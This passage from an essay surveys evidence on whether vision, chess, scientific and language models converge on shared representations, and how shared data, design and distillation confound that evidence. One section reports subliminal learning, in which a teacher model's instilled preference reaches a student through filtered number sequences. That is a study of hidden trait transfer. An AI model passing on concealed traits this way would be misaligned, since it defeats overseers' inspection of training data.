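Random noise scores about 0.03 on this measure. Above that level, agreement with other models was only about a third as high for the model trained on faces as for the one trained on ImageNet. The face collection was more than twice as large as ImageNet-1K, so a shortage of images cannot explain the difference. Mahner and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive because the collections differed in several ways at once and all four scores were low.

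Another 25 models, all trained on one collection of images of building interiors, also scored low. Their average scores were between about 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' narrow tasks, which ranged from removing noise to classifying objects. The classification tasks did produce the most universal dimensions, but the narrow range of images may also have contributed to the low scores.

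The study therefore shows that agreement persists after a change from one large collection of everyday photographs to another. It provides much less evidence about whether agreement would persist with images from a different kind of source.

It also casts doubt on Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable vision models agree more. Among the 101 models with a reported ImageNet accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and universality was −0.04. The two studies used different measures, but the earlier trend may also have come from the weak models' unusual training images.

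### Agreement with monkeys and people

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area that responds to objects. Across models, universality had a correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy of these predictions and 0.76 with how well a model predicted which of three objects people would judge least like the other two. Each model's 25 most universal dimensions predicted these judgements correctly 42% of the time on average, and its other 25 did so 37% of the time. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

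Mahner and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that models and brains both reflect the visual world. A reader drew a similar conclusion in *universal dimensions of visual representation*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier study in which the dimensions that networks shared were also the most brain-like. The reader called the study some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world is structured that way.

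The models' agreement with macaques may not be independent evidence of convergence, even though the macaques had never learned ImageNet's categories. People and macaques inherited similar visual systems, and people took the photographs and chose the categories from which the models learned. A model could therefore learn from human data a way of seeing that all primates share through common ancestry, and agree with a macaque for that reason. The test photographs add to this problem because people selected them to cover objects that people have names for.

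Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that had received extra training to match human judgements of similarity. The extra training made eight of the nine more universal and raised the average from 0.20 to 0.26. Making a model more human-like therefore made it more like other vision models, most of which had received no such training. This would happen if people and models had all found the same structure in the world, or if ordinary models had already absorbed human ways of sorting things from their training data.

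### Where models and visual cortex still differ

If models and brains were converging on one representation, better models should predict brains better. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, argues that this improvement has largely stopped. Models account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and that share has changed little in ten years. Mineault cites Linsley, Feng and Serre, who found that once models exceed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, further gains in accuracy come with worse predictions of high-level visual neurons. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on more data keeps making models' behaviour more like people's, but the match with neurons levels off.

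Muzellec and Kar found another difference when they reversed the prediction. Predicting a model's units from the activity of neurons was harder than predicting neurons from the model, and some units had no counterpart in the recorded activity. A high encoding score can hide such extra features, because the formula that predicts the brain can ignore them. Mineault suggests that models learn many fragile features that don't generalise well. Muzellec and Kar's results support this, since neurons better predicted the units of networks that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes to an image.

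These differences are compatible with the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found. In discussing similar research, Mineault points out that common measures of similarity give most weight to the few dimensions along which images vary most. Models and brains could share those dimensions and still differ in many smaller ones.

Models with similar encoding scores can also differ. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers then used each model to create images designed to control how strongly particular neurons fire, and showed the images to monkeys. The models differed on this test in ways that their predictions of brain activity had not revealed.

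The gaps are evidence against complete convergence between models and brains, but they don't show where the partial agreement comes from. Models and brains could agree because they represent the same world, and still differ because a brain has to work with slow, noisy cells and limited energy. If the agreement comes from human data instead, a model would match the brain only as far as that data reflects what the brain does.

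### Why partial agreement fits both explanations

In these experiments, models trained on different images still agreed to some extent, though how much depended on how different the image sources were. Classifiers trained on separate halves of one collection kept about four-fifths of their agreement. A model trained only on faces agreed with other models perhaps a third as much as a similar model trained on ImageNet did. Training on images of satellite views or cells made networks more brain-like, but less so than a network trained on everyday pictures.

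The world-driven explanation predicts this pattern. Networks trained on images of streets, coastlines or cells should all represent edges, for example. They should also differ, because a satellite image contains little information about what a dog looks like from the side.

A shared inductive bias would produce much the same pattern. DINOv3's training rewards it for representing different crops of one picture as similar, so it will tend to ignore an object's exact position, whether the picture shows a street or a cell. Three copies of DINOv3 trained on different images could therefore develop similar features, with some differences due to the images.

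Mahner and colleagues gave the same test photographs to 79 network designs with random connection strengths. When these untrained networks were compared with one another, their average universality was 0.22, slightly above the 0.20 for trained models. Design can evidently produce a similar amount of agreement without any learning. However, the untrained networks hardly agreed with the trained ones, scoring 0.05 where noise scores 0.03. The dimensions they shared were different from those the trained networks shared, and how much of these dimensions a network had was almost unrelated to how well it predicted IT neurons.

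Training therefore replaces the structure that networks share at the start with a different shared structure. We cannot tell from untrained networks whether this second structure comes from the images or from how the design and training objective affect what a network learns, because that effect appears only during training.

Researchers would need to vary the design, the objective and the source of the images together to separate these causes. Li and colleagues compared only networks of the same design, and Raugel and colleagues used only DINOv3. Mahner and colleagues included many designs and objectives, but nearly all their models learned from everyday photographs. A more informative comparison would pair a convolutional network trained on cells with a transformer trained on satellite images, using a different objective for each. Both would then be tested on images unlike those either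 had learned from. If they agreed much more after training than before, a shared design or shared photographs could not easily explain the increase.

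## Models trained without human text or photographs

Nearly all the models compared so far learned from photographs people took or text people wrote. A few AI systems learned instead from games they played against themselves or from simulations of atoms. These systems come closest to a separate lineage. If one of them learns a concept that people also use, training on records of human life cannot be the reason.

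### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without any human games. It started with a neural network whose connections were random and played against itself. The network guided a search through possible continuations, and training adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. AlphaZero became stronger than top human players and the best earlier chess programs.

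To find out whether the network had learned anything like human chess concepts, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used a method called probing. They treated a concept as a rule that gives every board position a number. A simple rule gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex rules, for concepts such as king safety, came from Stockfish, a chess program that relied on formulas written by people. For each concept, the researchers did the following:

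1. They took 100,000 positions from recorded human games and calculated the concept's value in each.
2. They gave the same positions to AlphaZero's network and recorded z, the list of activity levels in one layer.
3. They fitted a formula, w·z + b, which multiplies each activity level by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant. A penalty kept most of the weights at or near zero.
4. They measured how accurately the formula predicted the concept's value in 30,000 new positions.

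They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. They also applied the method to the board itself and to the untrained network, since a formula might work well even if AlphaZero had learned nothing. Number-tuned units, for example, appear even in untrained networks. But the formulas predicted many chess concepts poorly before training and for roughly the first 32,000 of the million training steps. Their predictions then improved quickly, so the network's design alone can't explain why these concepts appeared.

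Material, the total value of a player's pieces, was among the first concepts to influence AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) gained most of their influence after about 32,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values it gave the pieces were close to those in chess books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns.

The match with human concepts was incomplete. A longer version from 2021, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that a formula accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, but that some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover. In the fully trained network, threats were easier to recover from early layers than from late ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues,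 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

Successful probing is also weaker evidence than representational convergence. It shows that a probe can calculate king safety from AlphaZero's internal state, but not that the positions AlphaZero represents similarly are the ones a grandmaster considers similar. The probe might even rely on something that is only correlated with king safety. Because McGrath and colleagues chose the concepts in advance, they could not discover any that people lack.

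### Different routes through the opening

People and AlphaZero reached strong play by different routes. McGrath and colleagues measured how varied the first moves were by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each move, and the sum covers all 20 possible first moves. The entropy is 0 bits if every game starts with the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's entropy started at 4.32 bits and fell to an average of 2.86. In human play, entropy rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when most recorded games began with the same pawn move, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

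Part of this contrast may come from differences in which games were recorded. AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner, while databases of human games mostly contain games by fairly expert players. The earliest human figure is also based on only 135 games.

Separate training runs of AlphaZero didn't always agree with each other either. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. After training, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave the other reply 86% to 89%. The world-driven explanation predicts that learners should agree where the game clearly rewards one judgement, such as valuing a queen above a pawn, and may differ where it does not.

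### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's internal state along the preferred line and z⁻ its state along the weaker one. They chose the v with the smallest total weight, so that it would capture little beyond what distinguishes the two lines.

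Many of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

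In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated it to the same square. The detour weakened the defence of Black's king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Human players usually avoid such an exchange.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

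| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out.

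If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the absence of those concepts from human games doesn't mean that people and AlphaZero must represent chess differently, since people may just not have found them yet. To test whether the concepts were new, the researchers used AlphaZero's own network to represent the human games, so a concept that people know but that AlphaZero represents in an unusual way might have passed as new.

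### Why chess favours agreement

People fixed the rules of chess, so a human player and AlphaZero face the same small world. Both have complete information about the board, and both play to win. Chess therefore comes close to meeting the convergence theorems' assumption of common observations.

AlphaZero also started with some categories built in. Its input has a separate grid for each type of piece, so it never had to discover that queens and pawns are different kinds of thing. An animal gets no such list of the objects around it. AlphaZero is good evidence that learners with no shared training data can reach similar concepts when they have the same problem to solve, but much weaker evidence that all learners in nature face the same problem.

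### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models are a harder test because nobody invented the rules that atoms follow. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models. Some predict energies and forces from the three-dimensional positions of atoms. Others take molecules written as strings of characters, or the amino acid sequences of proteins. The main measure is a version of CKA that uses only near neighbours.

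Models with different kinds of input partly agreed. Agreement between models given small molecules as strings and models given their three-dimensional structures was higher than the highest reported between language and vision models. Models of protein sequences and protein structures agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best of these pairs. Among models that predict the energy of materials, more accurate models were more similar to the most accurate one, Meta's UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

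However, many of the models share a source of training data.

| Models | What they share |
|---|---|
| UMA and some versions of Orb, eSEN and EquiformerV2 | OMat24, a collection of simulated materials |
| MACE-MP and other versions of Orb, eSEN and EquiformerV2 | MPTrj, another collection of simulated materials |
| Molformer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT | PubChem, a database of molecules |
| ESM2, ESMC, ESM3, ProstT5 | UniRef50, a collection of protein sequences |
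| ESM3, ProstT5, ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN | The Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures |

The training data for the about 30 materials models in the top two rows also come from the same simulation method, density functional theory, which estimates a material's energy from the distribution of its electrons. The exact calculation is too difficult, so researchers use approximations, and all these models learned from versions of one called PBE. If PBE consistently misjudges some type of bond, the models will all tend to learn the same mistake.

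An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on MPTrj, so shared data mattered more than shared design. The MACE-OFF models learned from small molecules simulated with a different approximation. One of them predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its representation is less general, because Orb V3 does much better on a more varied set of molecules. But the weak agreement also fits the provenance-driven explanation, because MACE-OFF differs from the other models in its data and simulation method.

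The string models are better evidence because they learned from PubChem without any simulated energies. But for the small molecules in the test, the strings and the three-dimensional coordinates contain much the same information. These molecules were close to their most stable shapes, which depend mostly on which atoms are bonded to which, and the strings record those bonds. Chemists also designed the string notation around their own concept of a bond.

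Edamadaka and colleagues also gave the materials models large and varied molecules unlike their training data. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Models of the same design now resembled each other most, whatever data they had been trained on. The researchers conclude that the models defaulted to representations that were determined by their design and left out important chemical features.

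By measures of overall similarity, the models' representations were more alike for these unfamiliar molecules than for familiar materials, although they captured less about the molecules. Similar representations can therefore be a sign that models are missing the same information. On familiar materials, weak models' representations differed from one another, while accurate models' representations were similar. This is better evidence for a common structure, but that structure could be a property of the simulations rather than of the materials.

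### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomers can test models on records of the same object from instruments that detect different kinds of light. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave eleven families of models matched observations of galaxies. These included visible-light images from ground-based telescopes, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Models whose representations better predicted a galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation were also more alike in which galaxies they represented as close neighbours. As in the calibrated comparison of vision and language models, this trend did not extend to global similarity.

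Most of these models had learned from everyday photographs, so they only partly belong in this section. The researchers converted the telescope images into three-colour pictures to suit them. Only two model families specialised in astronomy: AstroPT, trained on galaxy images, and Specformer, trained on spectra. Agreement among the other models could come from what they had learned from those everyday photographs.

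Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, asked whether two representations that agree about neighbours also encode physical facts in the same way. They tested 36 models in 139 comparisons between surveys and found more agreement than chance in every one, even after correcting for the search across layers. Most comparisons gave a single model two surveys' images of the same galaxies. These comparisons show that the similarities persist when the telescope changes, but not that separate models converge.

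The researchers then fitted a linear formula to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. The average R² was 0.50 when they fitted and tested the formula on the same survey. When they applied it to the model's representations of images from the other survey, R² was negative in every case, with a median of −1.43, meaning the predictions were always worse than guessing the average redshift.

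These results are compatible because two representations can agree about which items are neighbours even if their directions differ. Two maps of a town can show the same houses close together even if one map is upside down, but a rule such as "higher on the page means further north" will work on only one of them. Agreement about neighbours is therefore a limited form of convergence, and it doesn't guarantee that a method of reading one representation will work on another. Refitting the formula for the second survey might have made it work there.

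Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined the representations of 22 models, and the result outperformed each individual model on 19 of 21 measures. They reasoned that if each model gives a noisy view of the same structure, combining models should cancel some of the noise. But combining them would also help if each had learned different facts about galaxies, so the improvement is weak evidence of convergence. Performance rose with both the number of models and the variety of designs, as we would expect if models of the same design tend to make the same mistakes.

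### Predicting what happens in a simulation

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five simulated tasks, including finding a way through a maze and moving a rope. Each model had a vision network, already trained and frozen, and a predictor that learned how the environment changes. The models used different vision networks but the same predictor design.

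During training, predictors attached to different vision transformers came to agree more about which situations were similar. This agreement did not simply carry over from the vision transformers. It usually fell when the predictors began to process the visual information and often rose again as they learned the task. The researchers also joined the early layers of one predictor to the late layers of another through a small trained adapter. One hybrid succeeded in 90% of the maze trials and 62% of trials in a harder task with a wall, but other hybrids almost always failed at the wall task.

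Predictors attached to ResNet, a convolutional network, did not converge with the others, so in this experiment a shared environment was not enough to overcome a difference in visual input. The cause of the convergence that did occur is uncertain, because the predictors also shared a design and a training objective. The vision networks had been trained on ordinary images, so these world models still depended indirectly on human photographs.

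### Senses, interests and theories

An obvious objection is that people also made the telescopes, datasets and simulations, so these systems have not really escaped human influence. This is true, but human involvement is only a confound if it could produce the agreement in question. An instrument that people built can still record things that they cannot see and did not expect. People shape data in at least three ways, and each can produce a different kind of false agreement:

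- **Selection by human senses** occurs when data keep only the differences that people can perceive, as ordinary colour photographs do.
- **Selection by human interest** occurs when people decide what to record, which can create false associations like the one between dogs and sofas.
- **Selection by human theory** occurs when people's ideas about how something works determine the data. Simulated energies and chemical notation are examples.

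| System | Free of human senses? | Free of human interest? | Free of human theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Within the game | Yes, apart from the rules |
| Models of simulated materials | Yes | No | No |
| Protein sequence models | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| AstroPT and Specformer | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| World models with pretrained vision | No | No | No |

Among models trained without human text or photographs, AlphaZero is least affected by these confounds. People chose the game and its goal, but AlphaZero's own play determined which positions it learned from, and no human strategy guided it. The training data for materials models doesn't depend on vision, but researchers chose which compounds to simulate and which approximation to use.

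Evolution produced protein sequences without regard to human ideas, but biologists decide which species to study, so some kinds of protein are much better represented than others. A telescope survey can record whatever is bright enough in its part of the sky, which makes it less selective than a photographer. But astronomers choose the wavelengths, process the raw signals, and pick which galaxies to examine in more detail. The satellite and cell images used to train the other networks are also only partly independent of human choices.

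Selection by theory differs from the other two because scientists test their theories against experiments. PBE is an approximation to quantum mechanics, which has passed a great many such tests, so models that learn from PBE simulations learn about real materials. But 30 models that agree with PBE don't provide 30 independent confirmations of it. Where PBE is wrong, a model that reproduces it more accurately will be further from the truth, and only measurements of real materials can reveal the error.

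## Language models that descend from common sources

The most striking recent evidence of agreement comes from language models. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took an internal state from one model, rotated and rescaled it, and put it into another. The second model then often gave the answer that corresponded to the transplanted state.

### Moving "France" between models

A language model given the words "The capital of Germany is" continues with "Berlin". When it processes the word "Germany", its early and middle layers build a state that later layers use to look up the answer. Cheng and colleagues replaced this state with one that a different model had built for "France". The transfer worked if the answer changed to "Paris".

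The two models store their states in different coordinates, so the researchers first had to find a conversion:

1. They took fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall and recorded each model's state at the subject of each fact.
2. They calculated the average state in the donor, μ_A, and in the recipient, μ_B.
3. They found the rotation R that best lines up the donor's states with the recipient's, and a single number s that makes their overall spread about equal.
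4. They converted each new donor state z into μ_B + sR(z − μ_A).

When two models have the same width, this conversion does not change which states are closest together, so it can work well only if the models already arrange countries, authors and other subjects in much the same way. Ridge regression, a more flexible conversion that can stretch and skew the states, did significantly better for only one of the 20 pairs of models and worse for 11.

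The study covered 12 models from eight families and 8,800 facts of 16 types. In the median pair, 41% of swaps produced the donor's answer. When the researchers instead inserted the recipient's own state for "France", the median was 55%, a practical ceiling for the method. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Converting a state through a third model kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of direct conversion.

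Two days later, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) argued that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. The transfer study is better evidence of convergence than a similarity score, because it shows that one model can use another's representation. But models trained on the same text with the same kind of network might also end up with representations that differ only by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found this in small transformers trained separately from different random starting points. Agreement between such copies is not independent evidence of how the world is arranged, so we need to know how independent the eight families are.

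### What the families have in common

One check is to sort the 20 pairs by whether both models belong to the same family.

| Pairs of models | Median success with the donor's state | Median success with the recipient's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Same family (9 pairs) | 43% | 56% |
| Different families (11 pairs) | 40% | 55% |

Belonging to the same family made little difference to the transfer, so whatever is particular to one developer, such as its private data or training recipe, probably explains little of it. But this comparison cannot rule out a source common to all eight families. It is also narrow, because ten of the 11 pairs from different families include the same model, Llama 3.1-8B.

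The most obvious common source is text. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, and many start from Common Crawl, so two companies can train on many of the same pages without exchanging data. Shared text is most likely to matter for facts about capitals and authors, because these appear on a great many of those pages.

A second source is copied weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many developers start from an existing model instead of from random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this. The test matches each unit of one model to the most similar unit of another. The matches come out in random order if the models had separate random starts, but a descendant mostly keeps its ancestor's order, so its 500th unit still matches the ancestor's 500th. The test identified all 69 related pairs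 among 21 models.

Zhu and colleagues used a version of the test for models of different sizes to trace the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta had cut down to make the smaller model. Both models are in the transfer study, where transfers between them reached about 93% and 85% of the success rate with the recipient's own state, compared with a median of about 73% across all pairs. Copied weights may therefore have helped here, but two transfers are too few to be sure.

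Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were separate, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Two models can therefore pass the test without being independent in the sense that arguments from convergence require.

All 12 models also share the transformer architecture. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) describes how designers inherit components from earlier systems by citing papers and reusing code. It also counts 14 features, including attention, that different research groups invented at least three times. Like eyes, shared components can therefore be inherited or arise independently, but either way they give the models a common inductive bias.

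### Learning from another model's outputs

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from text that the teacher wrote, or from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that developers commonly train small models on the probabilities from larger ones, and cite Gemma 2, one of the eight families, as an example.

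Distillation resembles horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium acquires genes from another that is not its parent. A gene for antibiotic resistance can spread this way among distantly related bacteria, so its history differs from their family tree. Similarly, a model with its own design and random starting weights can acquire behaviors from a competitor's model through distillation. Someone who compared only the weights would count the two models as separate lineages.

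The comparison between distillation and gene transfer fails in several ways. A transferred gene is a physical copy, and the recipient can use it because nearly all organisms share the same genetic code. A student model receives only the teacher's behaviour and has to develop its own internal states to reproduce it. If those states resemble the teacher's, the resemblance is partly a new result, though the teacher still determined what the student had to learn.

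Bacteria usually acquire a few genes at a time, while a student model can learn from millions of its teacher's answers, on every subject the teacher covers. Biologists can also recognise a foreign gene's DNA, but text from a model often has no identifying mark. Once people post that text online, other developers may train on it without knowing where it came from.

### Family trees from outputs

Researchers can recover some of this history from what the models write, even without records of how developers made them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. It treats the beginning of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant. Yax and colleagues took 128 beginnings from mathematical text or computer code, sampled 32 continuations of each from every model, and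 compared the first four characters of the continuations.

If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two models give to each continuation, their similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where the sums cover all beginnings and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S. Suppose there is one beginning with two possible continuations. Model A chooses the first 80% of the time, model B 60% and model C 10%. The similarity is 0.94 between A and B but only 0.35 between A and C, so the distances are about 0.06 and 1.1. A standard tree-building method then places A nearer to B.

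Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose developers had published their history, the method recovered the correct tree from the mathematical beginnings. With beginnings from computer code, it recovered the branches but put the root in the wrong place. In the larger tree, most models grouped with their own family. The exceptions included OPT, Pythia and a Falcon model, which appeared close together despite coming from different developers. Each of the three was trained on its own version of Common Crawl.

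These trees are limited evidence of descent. Biological methods put living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the branching points, so Mistral 7B, which is still in use, appears at a tip beside its own descendants. A more serious problem is that convergence, as well as descent, could make models' outputs similar. Yax and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing prompts that models continue in varied ways, unlike "May the force be", which nearly every model would complete with the same words. When many continuations are acceptable, a shared preference for one is more likely to come from a shared source.

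### A preference hidden in numbers

A student can also acquire a trait that has no visible connection to its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before.

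In their experiments, the preference passed from teacher to student through numbers only if both models started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Their explanation is that when two models have the same starting weights, adjusting the student to match any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the student starts from different weights, the same adjustment moves them in a different direction.

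Later studies found that a shared starting point strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

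Tang and colleagues more systematically varied what the models shared. They used small Pythia models, all trained on the same text but not always in the same order. They counted an effect as clear if a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs with a clear effect | Median rise in preference in those runs |
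|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs. When students learned from the teacher's word probabilities instead of its numbers, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of that effect came from the probabilities of animal names, which makes it easier to explain than learning from numbers.

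The effect still depends heavily on the conditions. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect in a small model after retraining all the weights.

Subliminal learning probably didn't produce the transfer of facts between families, because its effect through numbers is small when the models differ. But it shows that reading a model's training data is not enough to rule out a shared source. A love of cats has no basis in the numbers or in anything they describe, so two models that share it have not found the same structure in the world.

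### Untrained models that agree

Shared design may affect the usual similarity scores more than any of this does. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They then repeated the comparison with untrained versions of the same designs, which had random weights.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
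|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Model width may have inflated CKA here, but it can hardly explain the neighbour overlap, which would be below 0.01 by chance. The untrained models gave similar representations to many of the same pairs of problems. This is probably because an untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so its state at the end of a problem is close to an average over all the words. Two problems with many words in common will have similar averages, whatever the network's random weights.

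A CKA of 0.6 between trained models is therefore not evidence of convergence by itself, since untrained models can score higher. Subtracting the untrained score doesn't solve the problem, because the result, −0.25, has no sensible meaning as an amount of learned similarity. Training may replace the structure that untrained models share with a different shared structure, as it did in the vision networks that Mahner and colleagues compared. A lower score after training could then reflect similarity in more important respects.

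Usama and Chang go further and conclude that training drives models apart and that the remaining similarity is left over from shared design and shared data. The two averages cannot establish this, because they do not show whether trained models still resemble untrained ones. The gap also seems to depend on which problems are used. Elsewhere in the paper, trained models had an average CKA of 0.83 on problems that most of them solved and 0.90, close to the untrained score, on problems that most of them failed. Similarity was higher where the models did worse, as with the materials models on unfamiliar molecules, though mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern.

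*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture (whether models process text in one direction or both) predicted CKA better than the company or the origin of the training data did. A neighbour measure gave no clear result.

The transfer study is less vulnerable to this objection. An untrained model has not learned that Paris is the capital of France, so a swap could make it give that answer only by luck. The models' design could not have supplied such facts, though it may still have influenced how the trained models arranged them.

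### The same wrong answers

When models agree on a correct answer, they may agree because they learned it from the same pages or because it is true. Shared mistakes, such as giving Sydney as the capital of Australia, are more revealing because the agreement cannot be explained by the answer being true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

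| Collection of multiple-choice results | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

In the HuggingFace results, sharing a company raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But models of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

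In the Helm results, a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Agreement this close almost certainly has a shared source, so models from different companies do not necessarily have separate origins.

For most pairs the evidence is less clear, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has ten options, and any well-informed student can eliminate all but the right answer and two wrong ones. If two students each pick one of those wrong answers at random, they will agree half the time, even if they have never met or read the same book. More knowledgeable students will also agree more often when they are wrong, because they can eliminate more options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their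 measure treats all wrong answers alike. An error in the answer key would also increase agreement, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If three forecasters each give a 50% chance to something that then happens, all three are off by the same amount, though none has made a mistake. The paper also reports that the models' biases by topic closely matched those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, which points to human writing as a source of these biases.

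Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did more to separate shared mistakes from hard questions. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than that of nine independent judges would have been. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and this explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Some items may be hard for models in ways that human disagreement doesn't reveal, but most of the correlation probably has another cause.

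*SynthAVE* (2026) studied nine models that judged product descriptions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

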